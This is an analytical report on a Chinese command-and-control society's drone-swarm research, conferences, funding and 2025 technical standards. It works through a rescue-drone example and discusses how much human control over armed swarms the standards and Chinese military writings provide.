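# The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's work on drone swarms and unmanned systems

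## The institute and how it organises work on swarms

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC, 中国指挥与控制学会), also translated as the China Command and Control Society, is a national learned society in Beijing. Founded in 2012, it brings together universities, arms makers and military researchers who study how people and machines direct operations, in war and outside it. Drone swarms are one of its subjects. CICC holds a yearly conference on them, runs smaller forums for younger researchers, helps run a university research fund, and in 2025 issued voluntary technical standards for swarms.

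Command and control means the people, rules and equipment that a commander uses to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. The term is military, but a fire chief does much the same job, and CICC's meetings cover emergency management and air traffic as well as war. An unmanned system is a vehicle with no one aboard, in the air, on land or at sea, together with its payload, communication links and control equipment, including any ground station. A swarm is a group of such systems that share information and adjust to one another. Drones in a light show that follow pre-written paths are not a swarm in this sense, nor are drones that each have their own pilot, because the drones do not adjust to one another.

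Engineers want this adjustment mostly because of scale. *2026世界机器人大会* (Chen Yante 陈延特, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua from that August's World Robot Conference, gives the explanation of Yu Huan, co-founder of a Hangzhou drone company. If a central computer schedules every aircraft, each new aircraft adds to the load on the radio links and the scheduler, and a fault at the centre can disrupt the whole group. The alternative is to give each drone some ability to observe and judge, and to let it exchange only necessary information with those nearby. But Lü Feng, who runs a logistics-robot company, told the same conference that even if ten robots work well together, a hundred may not. Two robots that meet in a narrow passage, for example, may both back off, then both advance, and never get past each other.

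Cooperative control methods let members of a group coordinate their movement or tasks using information from one another. In the simplest textbook case, each craft repeatedly turns a little towards the average heading of the neighbours whose signals it receives. If these links connect the whole group, directly or through other craft, they all end up flying in the same direction without anyone having chosen it.

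Chinese-language work on this subject uses two terms for swarm intelligence, 集群智能 and 群体智能. *Swarms at War*, a 2017 China Brief article by the analyst Elsa Kania, treats them as more or less interchangeable. CICC's swarm committee has the first term in its name, which is sometimes translated as "cluster intelligence".

### Members and supervisors

The fullest English account of CICC, which reads as if the society wrote it, is in a listing for a volume of its conference papers on the bookselling site AbeBooks. It says CICC was founded on 16 September 2012 and is the only national-level academic society in its field. On 23 September 2025 CICC had 14,000 individual members, 229 institutional members, a council of 146, and 57 branches, made up of 47 technical committees and ten working committees. These totals do not separate soldiers from civilians, or missile institutes from university departments,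 so they are little help in judging how military the society is.

The society is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which gave it a 4A rating in 2018, one step below the top. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies, and works under CAST's direct leadership. The society can nominate candidates for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Membership of either academy is among the highest honours in Chinese science, so ambitious engineers presumably have a reason to care about their standing in CICC even if command as a subject doesn't interest them.

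A Chinese national society is much closer to the state than the English term "learned society" suggests. The general rules issued by CAST, the Party's science association, require these societies to uphold the central leadership of the Communist Party and to serve scientists, innovation, public understanding of science, and decisions by the Party and the government (中国科协, 2019). According to CAST's working notes for societies, *全国学会年检、换届工作提示* (2021), each society files an annual report and audited accounts, which CAST checks first. A civilian ministry then audits a sample of one in ten and publishes its verdicts. Formal supervision therefore comes from CAST and the ministry, not from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

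The committees are not separate legal entities. Under CAST's trial rules, a branch takes direction from the society's council, may not write its own charter, and must include the society's full name in its own. The society is legally responsible for what its committees do. Anything the swarm committee organises is therefore a CICC activity, even if a few professors did all the work.

Military subjects were prominent in the field from early on. *China issues first report on command and control* (Jiang, 2016) described a CICC survey of Chinese papers from 2010 to 2015. Simulation and modelling was the most common topic, most of the modelling concerned military matters, and cyberspace was not among the top ten topics.

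### The swarm committee and its conference

CICC has a committee on swarm intelligence and cooperative control, and the society's annual conference on the subject is the Chinese Conference on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control (CCSICC). The ninth met in Shanghai from 31 October to 3 November 2025. The journal *Drones*, which had a stand there, described it in a notice titled *The 9th Chinese Conference on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control* as one of the most influential conferences in China on its subjects, and noted that it is listed in CAST's catalogue of significant academic meetings. The catalogue entry is a better sign of the conference's influence than the journal's description, because *Drones* was an exhibitor and therefore not neutral.

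The programme follows the parts of a working swarm fairly closely. The blurb for *Proceedings of 2025 9th Chinese Conference on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control*, edited by Wang, Dong and Song, lists communication and networking, perception and location, decision and planning, cooperative control, cooperative guidance, and simulation and assessment. Most of these topics also apply to civilian swarms, such as a fleet of crop sprayers. Cooperative guidance, which means steering several vehicles so that they reach a target together, has a more military history, and the vehicles were traditionally missiles.

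The conference invited papers in Chinese and English, and the organisers offered to recommend the best English ones to international journals, including *Drones*. One volume of the proceedings, subtitled *Swarm Optimization Technologies*, runs to 689 pages. The Swedish bookseller Adlibris lists *Proceedings of 2025 9th Chinese Conference on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control* (2026) with a publication date of 4 May 2026. Proceedings this open are a good guide to what the engineers are trying to do, but they reveal little about what the PLA has, because work that the armed forces consider sensitive is unlikely to be sold to the public.

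CCSICC takes place every year, so the tenth would have fallen in 2026. By early December no announcement or report of it was easy to find, but it may still have taken place.

### The youth forum of March 2023

Between the big conferences, the committee runs youth forums, the seventh of which took place on 24 March 2023. The host's account, *7th Youth Forum on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control Held* (Dong, 2023), reports an audience of about 60 in the room and more than 4,000 online, watching through CICC's WeChat channel and Tencent Meeting. Both figures come from the organiser, and the online count may well include people who watched only briefly.

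CICC sponsored the forum. The joint hosts included CICC's swarm committee, two parts of Beihang University in Beijing (the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and the School of Automation Science and Electrical Engineering), and the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which belongs to the state aircraft maker AVIC and designs fighters. Dong reports seven invited speakers and names six, all from universities: Beihang, Dalian University of Technology, Tsinghua, Beijing University of Technology, East China University of Science and Technology, and Southeast University.

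Their talks covered how a vehicle navigates and finds its position without help, how to combine readings from many sensors, how to make good decisions when no single member has all the information, and how to control a group. They also covered "cooperative game and confrontation", the mathematics of one team of machines working against another. All the talks concerned what the organisers called complex open environments, meaning places that have not been prepared for robots. Dong's summary mentions prospects for engineering use but gives no trial results, so the forum is evidence of a research agenda but not of any test flights.

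The forum's host was Dong Xiwang, whose posts at the time are the clearest example of how the institutions overlap. Dong was deputy secretary general of CICC, which sponsored the forum. Dong was also a professor at Beihang and deputy dean of its Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and deputy chief engineer for artificial intelligence at AVIC's Shenyang institute, which designs aircraft. Beihang and the Shenyang institute both helped to host the forum.

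Dong has since moved up at Beihang, and the 2025 proceedings describe Dong as dean of its Institute of Unmanned System. They give the CICC title of deputy secretary general to a co-editor, Peng Song. They do not mention Dong's Shenyang post, but the biography is short and Dong may still hold it. Dong also gives talks well outside CICC's circle. Zhu Hanbin (朱汉斌, 2026), in *2026年低空技术与智能系统国际学术会议召开*, reports that Dong lectured on the theory of cooperative control for aircraft swarms on 17 October 2026, at a conference that a college in Shanxi province organised for some 260 people.

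The overlap extends beyond Dong. One academic's page at Xi'an Jiaotong University (西安交通大学) lists a seat on CICC's swarm committee and a post on its youth committee, along with memberships of the Chinese simulation and automation societies and editorial work for several journals of the IEEE, the American-based engineering association.

Dong's case shows that the same people, and very likely the same problems, move between a university laboratory, a fighter designer and the society's committees, but such posts are not a chain of command. An arms maker's engineers will take an interest in what the customer wants even without orders. Orders from the PLA leave different evidence, and Kania's article gives examples: funding guidelines in which the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department asked for research on self-organising networks for "bee swarm" drones, and a defence laboratory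 fund that supported work at Beihang on controlling crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. In these cases a military body picks the topic and pays for the work, and nothing comparable is visible behind the youth forum.

### The larger meetings and the exhibition

Swarms are also a small part of CICC's general meeting, the China Conference on Command and Control. The thirteenth conference, held in Beijing from 15 to 17 May 2025, had more than thirty topics, ranging from counter-terrorism and "smart barracks" to city management and blockchain. Two covered command and control of unmanned systems, and swarm intelligence with cooperative control.

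The fourteenth China Command and Control Conference was scheduled for 14 to 16 May 2026 at the China National Convention Center in Beijing, alongside a trade fair called the China (Beijing) Military Intelligent Technology Equipment Expo. According to an advance listing, CNToolbox's *14th China Command and Control Conference*, visitors were expected from the armed forces, the armed police and the weapons, shipping and aerospace groups. The exhibitors it named included the Second and Third Academies of the state aerospace industry, which develop missiles, and the chip maker Loongson. The listed exhibits included unmanned systems, visual control systems and network security.

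The numbers in that listing are inconsistent forecasts. It gives more than 500 exhibitors in one place and more than 1,200 companies in another, and either 10,000 visitors or "tens of thousands". These figures are a poor basis for estimating CICC's reach. A sister fair was due in Nanjing from 11 to 13 September 2026, again with CICC as organiser and with a commercial exhibition company as host, according to CNToolbox's *2026 Second China (Nanjing) Military Intelligent Technology Equipment Expo*.

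Information is firmer about a newer conference series on large AI models and decision-making, which has its own CICC committee. Wang Qian (王倩, 2026) reported on the third conference in the *Yangcheng Evening News* article *从生成到行动 迈向自主决策新范式*. More than 500 people met in Guangzhou from 4 to 6 November 2026. The last day had 66 talks in 11 parallel sessions, one of them on large models and swarm intelligence and another on large models and command decisions.

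The military side of this conference was much more obvious than at the youth forum. The College of Systems Engineering at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, was one of the organisers. Wu Mingxi, formerly a chief scientist at the state arms maker Norinco, spoke about drone warfare in recent conflicts and the extent to which smarter drones improve reconnaissance and strikes. Lu Zhenlin, from a space-industry institute, described the technology behind an "intelligent kill web", which links sensors and weapons in different domains into one network and uses computers to merge target data and help with planning. Other speakers discussed wasted computing capacity and the simulation of social behaviour. PLA researchers therefore take part directly in CICC's work as organisers, and the society lets weapons specialists address civilian ones. Wu and Lu were offering analysis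 and proposals, which are not evidence of procurement decisions.

### The university fund

CICC also helps fund research on a small scale. Together with the Ministry of Education's research development centre for universities (教育部高等学校科学研究发展中心), it set up a fund for "cooperative intelligence in unmanned swarms". The centre issued a detailed call for applications for the second phase, *中国高校产学研创新基金-无人集群协同智能项目（二期）申请指南说明* (2024). Universities had until 30 November 2024 to apply. Projects were to run from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026, but complicated ones could be extended to two years in total, so some may still be running.

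Each project receives support worth 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, but only 50,000 to 250,000 yuan of that (roughly 7,000 to 35,000 US dollars) is research money. The rest comes as software, hardware and services. A grant of this size might support one or two students and buy some small drones, but it would not pay for building a weapon.

Applicants could choose from twelve set topics. Several concern single vehicles: a reliable small airframe, object recognition, navigation where satellite signals fail, and decision-making that improves with experience. Others concern groups, including a radio network that organises itself without a central node under jamming, a framework for drones to divide tasks and plan paths among themselves, joint target recognition, automatic mission planning for large groups, and traffic rules for mixed fleets of air and ground vehicles. One topic covers testing with real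 and simulated vehicles in the same exercise.

It is hard to say whether this is military research. Teams that proposed their own subject could choose from five non-military fields: the low-altitude economy (the Chinese policy term for business with drones and other low-flying aircraft), firefighting and emergencies, power-line inspection, delivery, and artificial intelligence. The set topic on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together uses air traffic and deliveries as its examples, although in defence writing the phrase usually means a fighter with drone wingmen.

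But another set topic is multi-drone "confrontation" in a contested radio environment, where the swarm has to identify the source of interference, decide on a response and protect itself from electronic attack, abilities that have little use in parcel delivery. One of the simulators offered to grant-holders is for battles between large swarms, and can train algorithms for a hundred craft or more. The organisers probably wanted methods that would serve either civilian or military purposes, and did not try to separate the two.

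The selection rules exclude purely theoretical work and favour results that others can copy and put to use. The university shares any intellectual property with the fund's partners, and CICC provides technical support. The call does not require applicants to buy extra equipment or software from "the supporting company". It does not name the company, so it is not clear who provides the fund's money.

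## How the institute's standards say a swarm should work

On 29 September 2025 CICC issued eight technical standards on swarms, numbered T/CICC 02001 to 02008, which took effect the same day. The series is titled *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*. Standard 02001 defines the vocabulary and 02002 lays out the overall architecture. The next four cover situation awareness, decision-making, route planning and motion control. The last two cover scoring a swarm and testing it.

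All eight are group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary technical standards issued by an association, as distinct from national or military standards. They are not evidence that anyone has built a swarm this way. They cover the research, assessment, testing, deployment and operation of unmanned systems.

Academics did much of the drafting. Southeast University in Nanjing is listed first among the eleven organisations that drafted the architecture standard. The others are five universities, a research institute and four companies, including the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan. No PLA unit is on that list. Sixteen organisations drafted CICC's testing standard, including the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and an agricultural company from Qiandao Lake.

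The architecture would suit a civilian swarm as well as a military one, but CICC clearly had military users in mind too. The scoring standard refers to battlefields and enemies, and the planning standard lists mounted weapons as a possible payload alongside cameras and radar.

In a hypothetical civilian use of the scheme, a mountain rescue team sends six drones to search a valley for a missing walker. Partway through, drones 5 and 6 fly behind a ridge. They can still communicate with each other, but they lose contact with the base and the other four drones.

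### From sensor readings to movement

The architecture is a loop of six layers, and the first is situation awareness. Each drone collects data about itself (position, speed, battery), its surroundings (wind, terrain, obstacles) and any "target", which here means an object of interest. The swarm cleans the data, aligns it to a common clock and map, and merges what different drones detected. If drone 2 picks up a warm patch and drone 3 photographs a red jacket nearby, the software must determine whether both come from the same person or from two separate things.

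The result is a shared picture of the situation and an estimate of what may happen next. CICC also wants swarm members to check that their pictures match one another and reality, and to correct them when agreement falls below a threshold. A human commander confirms the key information.

The decision layer uses this picture and an order from a higher level to assign tasks and resources. Under CICC's terminology standard, the system interprets the order, ranks the objectives, breaks the job into subtasks, groups the craft, and compares several possible plans. In the valley, it might split "find the walker" into searches of six strips of ground and assign the best infrared camera to the most wooded one.

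This layer reassigns tasks when there is a local problem, such as a broken camera on drone 3. After a major change, for example if somebody finds the walker's rucksack in the next valley, it reworks the whole plan.

In CICC's mixed design, a centre optimises the whole swarm while the members also decide locally. The base has the overall view, so it can divide the valley sensibly and avoid sending two drones to the same place. Drone 4 is better placed to decide how to get round a tree, which it might hit if it had to ask the base first.

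This mixture can produce conflicts between a drone and the base, and the architecture does not settle which prevails. For example, Drone 4 might plan to circle back over a possible footprint when the base's plan is for it to finish its strip before the battery runs low. CICC is more definite about competition for airspace. The system combines task urgency, each drone's spare capacity and the conditions into a single priority number, and the drone with the higher number goes first. The resulting order carries a version number and an expiry time.

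Route planning then determines how the drones will move to carry out the assignment. It needs a map, each drone's state and limits, the condition of the radio links, and the goals. It first produces a path, a line through space that avoids obstacles, and then a trajectory, which adds the time the drone should reach each point. Two paths can cross safely if the drones pass the crossing at different times, so the planner can avoid a collision by either delaying a drone or changing its route.

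CICC lists six kinds of event that can trigger replanning at this stage:

| Event | Condition | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision is closer in time than a safe stop | A rescue helicopter crosses drone 2's route |
| Deviation | A drone stays too far off its trajectory for too long | Wind pushes drone 1 towards the slope |
| Resources | Energy is too low for the task, or a key part fails | Cold drains drone 3's battery |
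| Communications | Delay or data loss exceeds a limit | The ridge blocks drones 5 and 6 |
| Task | The decision layer or a person changes the task | A witness saw the walker by the river |
| Failed plan | Conditions differ too much from what the plan assumed | Fog closes the upper valley |

If an event crosses only a local threshold, the affected drones replan. If it crosses a global threshold, or several members' problems are linked, the whole group replans. Designers set nearly all the thresholds themselves, according to the craft, the task and the risk, so two swarms that follow the standard could react very differently to the same gust of wind. One of the few fixed figures is the limit on errors in formation, communication and task consistency after replanning, which must stay below 10 per cent of the original design. CICC does not explain how to measure three such different things against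 one limit.

Motion control is the layer that drives the motors. It turns the trajectory and timed actions it receives into control signals. CICC sets its requirements according to how severe the conditions are. In normal conditions, the drone has to follow its trajectory, stay level and act on schedule. Under disturbance, it relies on safety margins in the design, ways of working around broken parts, and encryption and frequency-hopping radio to protect against attack. A monitoring function checks for problems throughout, and if there is a serious fault or a lost link, the system switches to a backup mode or replans the task.

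The remaining two layers are evaluation and testing. The evaluation layer scores the first four layers using records of their performance, and CICC also intends poor results during a mission to prompt replanning. The testing layer tests the complete system to provide evidence that it works before deployment.

### When the links fail

The swarm first has to detect the communication failure. The base sends an order to drone 5, gets no confirmation and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, it starts its procedure for communication failures. Drones 5 and 6 can detect on their own that messages have stopped arriving.

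The architecture requires a member that has lost its network connection to be able to carry out preset tasks alone, using stored knowledge and its own sensors. Drones 5 and 6 would therefore keep searching their strips, perhaps with a stored instruction to fly home when the battery reaches 30 per cent. CICC makes no exception here for particular kinds of task, so what a machine may do while out of contact depends on what someone loaded into it beforehand.

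It also has to avoid hitting its former neighbours. CICC asks planners to give each craft a minimum safety radius for such moments, based on how fast it can move and how quickly it can react. A drone flying at 10 metres a second that needs three seconds to respond covers 30 metres before it reacts, so two flying straight at each other close a gap of 60 metres.

Meanwhile, the other four drones have to regroup. CICC requires the swarm to detect when it loses members and then rearrange its tasks, formation, radio routes and flow of information to minimize the effect on the mission. Drone 4 could take over some of drone 5's strip, and drone 3 could climb above the ridge to act as a relay.

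But the four drones on the near side of the ridge can't tell whether drone 5 has crashed or is still working. If they wrongly assume a crash, they will search some ground twice and may meet drone 5 coming the other way. If they wrongly assume it is still working, part of the valley may go unsearched. The architecture has no rule for telling these cases apart, and I expect this to be one of the harder things to get right in a real swarm.

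When the links are poor, members should cooperate in simpler ways, using local information, preset rules or negotiation with members still in range. The rescue drones might stop sharing video and exchange only their positions and the words "searched" or "found". If a drone cannot produce a workable new plan in time, under the planning standard it enters a safe mode, which may mean stopping, returning or destroying itself. The system must also keep a channel for a person to take over.

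When drones 5 and 6 come out from behind the ridge, the swarm has to resynchronise quickly. The two drones report which ground they have covered, and every drone updates the shared table of which drone will use which airspace and when. Version numbers help to show which order is the latest, but they can't resolve a disagreement where drones 4 and 5 both searched the same clearing and only one detected a jacket.

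### How members reach agreement

CICC's planning standard requires drones that have lost contact with the base to reach a common decision through a "distributed consensus algorithm" within N rounds of messages, but it doesn't specify the algorithm or the value of N.

The basic consensus rule extends the textbook case of matching headings to any number the drones need to agree on. In each round, every member moves its value part of the way towards its neighbours' values:

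new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × the sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all neighbours j

Here xᵢ is member i's current value, xⱼ is a neighbour's, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step.

For example, drones 1 to 4 might need to agree on a search height. They start with 80, 100, 120 and 180 metres, each receives data only from the drones numbered directly before and after it, and ε is 0.25. Drone 2 is 20 metres higher than drone 1, so drone 1 moves up by a quarter of 20, to 85. Drone 2 has one neighbour 20 metres below it and another 20 metres above, so it stays at 100. Drone 3's neighbours differ from it by −20 and +60, which add up to 40, so it moves up by 10 to 130. Drone 4 is 60 metres above its only neighbour, so it moves down by 15 to 165.

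After one round the heights are 85, 100, 130 and 165 metres. The gap between highest and lowest has shrunk from 100 metres to 80, and the average is still 120. If the links hold and work in both directions, further rounds bring all four drones arbitrarily close to 120 metres, although no drone calculates the average. The heights may overshoot if the step ε is too large, but any value below 0.5 is safe when each drone has at most two neighbours.

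If the two drones behind the ridge, drones 5 and 6, start at 60 and 100 metres, they will settle on 80. The drones within each group then agree, but the two groups have settled on different values.

Under this rule, the drones can also agree on 120 metres even if flying at that height would send one of them into a cliff. If a faulty drone keeps broadcasting 180 and never adjusts, it will gradually pull the others up to 180. After a fixed number of rounds, the drones generally agree only approximately, so the designers need to decide how close is close enough. Averaging also makes no sense for many decisions. If half the drones propose searching the river and half propose the forest, searching the midpoint won't help the walker. Choices like that need a vote, an auction or some other procedure.

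### Other designs from the same circle

Dong Xiwang, the Beihang professor who hosted CICC's youth forum in 2023, has a similar scheme with five parts. *Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists them in order as interaction, perception, cognition, decision and execution. IOODA adds an I for interaction to OODA (observe, orient, decide, act), an American military model of decision-making.

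Much of this matches CICC's loop under other names. Perception and cognition together correspond to CICC's situation awareness, and Dong's decision stage includes the planning that CICC treats separately. CICC also adds evaluation and testing.

The more interesting difference is where each design puts communication. Dong and colleagues put interaction first, and describe the core of cooperation as exchanges between each member and a limited number of local neighbours. In CICC's architecture, the network supports all the layers without being one of them, and a command centre manages the overall task. The problem of drones 5 and 6 comes at the start of Dong's version, because everything later depends on which drones can communicate with each other. I suspect engineers could build much the same swarm from either diagram, because CICC also asks for a network that organises itself. Dong's article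 reviews methods rather than reporting a trial, so it cannot show which arrangement works better.

Papers from CICC's general conference can also be some way from working hardware. At the eleventh China Conference on Command and Control, in 2023, three researchers from the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan presented *Key Technologies for Heterogeneous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Cross-Domain Collaborative Operations* (Ren, Wang and Yang, 2024), a study of mixed drone swarms. They reviewed foreign projects, including those of the American defence research agency DARPA and the French aircraft maker Dassault, then discussed the technologies such a swarm would need, including a command architecture and cooperative planning. The swarm's stated purpose was to act against an enemy's air-defence warning system. The study was a survey and analysis, and the researchers did not simulate or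 fly a swarm.

*Research on autonomous decision method of multi unmanned system*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Autonomous Unmanned Systems, proposes a hierarchical behaviour tree, a set of nested rules that turns a general order into actions for each machine, so that commanders have fewer orders to give. Engineers can reuse parts of the tree and rearrange them for different groups. The reported delay for action instructions was only 250 milliseconds, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the instructions.

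### Scoring and testing a swarm

In standard 02007, CICC scores the first four layers with formulas, many of them simple proportions. If testers hide five dummies in the valley and the drones detect four, the detection rate is 0.8. Other measures include the share of conflicts the planner resolves, the time it takes to replan, and the average error in following a trajectory.

The index for coping with faults is the effectiveness of the members that can still do their job divided by the effectiveness of the whole group. If two of six equally effective drones fail completely, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. If drones 5 and 6 keep searching properly behind the ridge, it stays at 1. A group therefore scores higher when its members can work alone, which fits the rules for lost links.

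CICC combines the measures into a total between 0 and 1. Experts rank the measures by importance, and the test data then help set the weights through a quantity called entropy. A measure that barely varies between test samples has high entropy and gets little weight from the data, because it does not help tell the samples apart. The unscaled entropy weight is zero when two samples both score 0.5, and about 0.53 when they score 0.9 and 0.1. A measure can never outweigh one the experts ranked above it, which limits the effect of the data. Even so, the same swarm could get a different total if testers assessed it alongside different samples.

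CICC grades a total below 0.35 as "simple intelligence", one from 0.35 to 0.75 as "group collaboration", and anything higher as "swarm intelligence". It sets no overall pass mark. It mentions an accuracy of at least 0.8 and a delay of at most 200 milliseconds only as examples of the thresholds that standards usually contain.

Some of the formulas need correcting before use. One of the two definitions of replanning time has the start and finish reversed, so a literal reading gives a negative number. The formula for a "comfortable" trajectory adds speed to acceleration, which have different units. In the testing standard, the instruction for measuring how accurately drones sense light is to record the number of task requirements covered, which appears to be text from another table.

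The test procedure is more convincing. Under 02008, testing starts with a computer simulation, then connects real hardware to simulated surroundings, and then moves to physical vehicles. Testers write a report after each stage, and the system must pass a review before going on. CICC distinguishes groups of 2 to 8, 9 to 20, and more than 20 craft, so the six rescue drones would count as a small swarm. They would not qualify if they were all identical, because the test set-up requires at least two types of craft.

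Tests should cover a sunny day, rain at dusk and fog at night, with communication delays from 50 milliseconds to two seconds, no satellite navigation, and failed members. The outdoor site should be at least two kilometres by two. One physical test closely resembles the valley example. The ground station orders chosen members to leave the network or go to sleep, and the testers time how long the others take to rebuild their connections. They also divide the number of working links by the maximum possible. Four remaining drones can form six pairs, so if five pairs are in contact, the rate is 0.83.

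The firm numerical limits in 02008 apply mainly to the measuring equipment and the data. For instance, testers may lose no more than 1 per cent of the data, and the craft's clocks must agree to within 10 milliseconds. CICC sets no minimum number of links to restore and no maximum time for doing so, so the reviewers at each stage have to decide what is good enough.

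## What is said about human control of swarms

A commander who uses a swarm can keep or hand over each of four decisions: setting the mission, choosing the targets, authorising force and stopping the system. Suppose an army sends six drones carrying explosives into a valley, and an officer sets their mission by ordering them to destroy any truck-mounted air-defence radar there before noon. A person or the software then has to decide whether a vehicle under the trees is a radar truck, and whether to hit it when there is a farmhouse 100 metres away. An officer who only sets the mission may never learn about the farmhouse. If a ceasefire begins at 11.30, someone also has to call off the attack.

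### What the standards leave to a person

Under CICC's standards, people set the mission. The terminology standard, 02001, defines decision-making as the process by which unmanned systems autonomously produce a joint plan of action from an overall goal and the current situation. A higher level of command provides the goal, but the system has to interpret it, including the intent behind the order and any limits on carrying it out. For example, an order that refers to "any radar" could include a broken one or a weather radar. Outside 02004, the standard devoted to decision-making, the series has no step in which the system repeats its interpretation to the officer before it sets off.

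The machine does much of the work of choosing targets, although the English terms in the standards obscure this. The Chinese word 目标 can mean either a goal or a target. In 02001, 目标排序 appears in English as "objective ranking" and means putting the goals of a task in order. The architecture standard, 02002, uses the same term for screening and ranking "target objects" to get the most benefit from the action. Under the situation awareness standard, 02003, the system calculates a threat value for each target from data such as its type, speed, distance and weapons, and ranks the targets in the order they should be dealt with. The planning standard, 02005, also gives weight to a target's importance in the other side's network and to how soon a moving target might escape.

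Under 02003, commanders specify what information the system should collect, contribute expert knowledge, point out valuable targets the system may have missed, and give final confirmation of the core information. A commander could presumably use that final step to remove a farm lorry wrongly listed as a radar truck, but CICC mentions only adding targets. Confirming that a vehicle is a radar truck is also different from giving permission to destroy it.

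None of the seven standards other than 02004 requires a person's approval before an attack. Such a requirement would most naturally appear in 02004, the decision-making standard, so its absence from the others doesn't show that CICC left it out of the series. The series also covers civilian drones, and its drafters may have expected armed forces to write their own rules on the use of weapons.

The gap still matters because the other standards cover actions that could involve weapons. The motion-control standard, 02006, gives releasing an object at a target as an example of an action that a craft must perform at the planned time. The object could be a life jacket or a bomb. The scoring standard, 02007, lists attacking targets among the tasks used to judge a swarm's control, but it has no measure of whether a person approved the attack.

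CICC is more definite about intervention. The architecture includes a terminal where operators can see each craft's position and condition, follow the task, receive warnings, issue instructions and intervene. The planning standard requires a channel for manual takeover, remotely or on site. Once a person takes over, the system must suspend automatic replanning, show the current situation and confirm the transfer of control. The clause does not specify what happens to an attack already under way, or how quickly the transfer must occur.

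The testing standard, 02008, has no procedure for checking whether a human can take over a swarm or order it to stop. The closest test measures how quickly a swarm reconnects after some members leave the network, which does not show how reliably an armed drone would obey an order to break off.

### Intervention after a lost link

CICC lists communications failure among the emergencies that manual takeover is meant for, but remote takeover needs a working link. If drones lose contact when they fly behind a ridge, for example, the officer cannot take them over remotely. A team member near a rescue drone could take over on site if they have a controller, but this is much less likely to work for a drone over enemy territory.

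Under CICC's lost-link rules, a drone continues its task if it can, and enters its safe mode only when it cannot find a workable new plan in time. If drone 5 were armed and had a good battery and a clear route, these rules would therefore not automatically make it abandon its task.

The officer's control over drone 5 now depends on instructions given before the link failed. The strictest instruction would let it keep searching but not attack, although an enemy could then stop the whole swarm from attacking by jamming its radios. A narrow permission might let it attack one identified truck, within a marked area, until noon. A broad one might let it attack anything the software classifies as a radar. All three are compatible with CICC's requirement that a disconnected member be able to carry out preset tasks, but the broad one leaves both the choice of target and the final decision to use force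 to the drone.

None of them deals with the ceasefire at 11.30. Drone 5 would need an earlier deadline, or a rule that its permission expires unless the officer keeps renewing it.

The two drones could check each other. 02003 calls for several machines to compare their results when judging a target's intentions, to reduce mistakes. If each drone is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But if they run the same software and the same camouflage fools both, the figure could stay close to 10 per cent. Agreement between machines is therefore a weak substitute for a person with other information.

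### Levels of control in Chinese military writing

In an April 2025 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, the analysts Chen and Stewart draw three levels of human involvement from Chinese military writing. A human in the loop directs each action. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene. When the human is outside the loop, the system acts on its own interpretation of the commander's intent.

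The levels are more useful when applied to one decision at a time. A swarm could choose its own routes with nobody in the loop and still need an officer to approve every strike. CICC's series does not sort systems by these labels, but the terminal and takeover channel it describes resemble human-on-the-loop supervision. Drone 5 operates with humans out of the loop while the ridge blocks its radio, whatever label the designers gave the system.

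Chen and Stewart find that most Chinese concepts have a person approve strikes, and that the most authoritative military texts say little about autonomy. These findings give little support either to the idea that the PLA has settled on swarms that attack by themselves or to the idea that a firm rule forbids them. FlightGlobal's article on the institute's study also reports that technical problems with autonomy and command, underdeveloped doctrine and limited operator training have slowed the PLA's adoption of swarms.

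CNA, an American research organisation, studied Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 for *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025). It found an intent to accelerate the development, testing and use of uncrewed systems, especially swarms, partly because Chinese writers see American drones as a threat. This intent does not show which decisions the swarms will make.

The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has published different views on human control. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises two of the newspaper's articles. In one, a researcher from the PLA Naval Research Academy argues that people will remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to planning and carrying out the mission. The other predicts that technology will push armed forces towards command with a human on the loop.

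A *PLA Daily* essay of 29 October 2026 puts much more emphasis on independence. In *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on unmanned precision-destruction operations"), Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (王俊, 闫振生, 2026) argue that the older way of fighting, led by people and carried out step by step, no longer suits fast, intense wars. They want large numbers of cheap, expendable craft to attack command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's capacity to wage war. If some craft are destroyed or lose their links, the others should fill the gaps and keep fighting.

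Wang and Yan call for swarms to depend less on instructions from the rear and to get better at judging the situation, allocating tasks and attacking on their own. They also want drones to navigate by sight and by matching the terrain, so they can operate without outside navigation or communications. They do not mention a person approving a strike, or what a swarm should do about civilians.

Because of that omission, "instructions from the rear" could mean only detailed orders about routes and formations, with an officer still authorising the attack, or it could include the authorisation itself. Wang and Yan's text supports the second reading, since they list assault alongside judgement and allocation, and a swarm designed to fight on without communications cannot receive permission at the last moment. At the very least, they are proposing to hand over more of the choice of targets to the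 swarm.

The essay appeared under the heading "military forum". Its publication suggests that the editors consider the view acceptable, but it is two writers' argument about how the PLA should fight and doesn't establish doctrine. It also can't show that the newspaper's position has changed since 2022, because different people wrote the earlier articles.

### Why give a swarm more freedom

Jamming is probably the strongest reason to let a swarm act without human approval. An officer cannot approve anything while the link is jammed, and a swarm that has to wait for approval is useless until the jamming ends. In *有人/无人机智能协同* ("Intelligent cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft"), Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng and colleagues (2024), from Beihang University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and a state electronics institute, list completing a mission after communications fail among the main challenges.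 They also argue that remote control from a ground station cannot meet the needs of a complex, changing battlefield.

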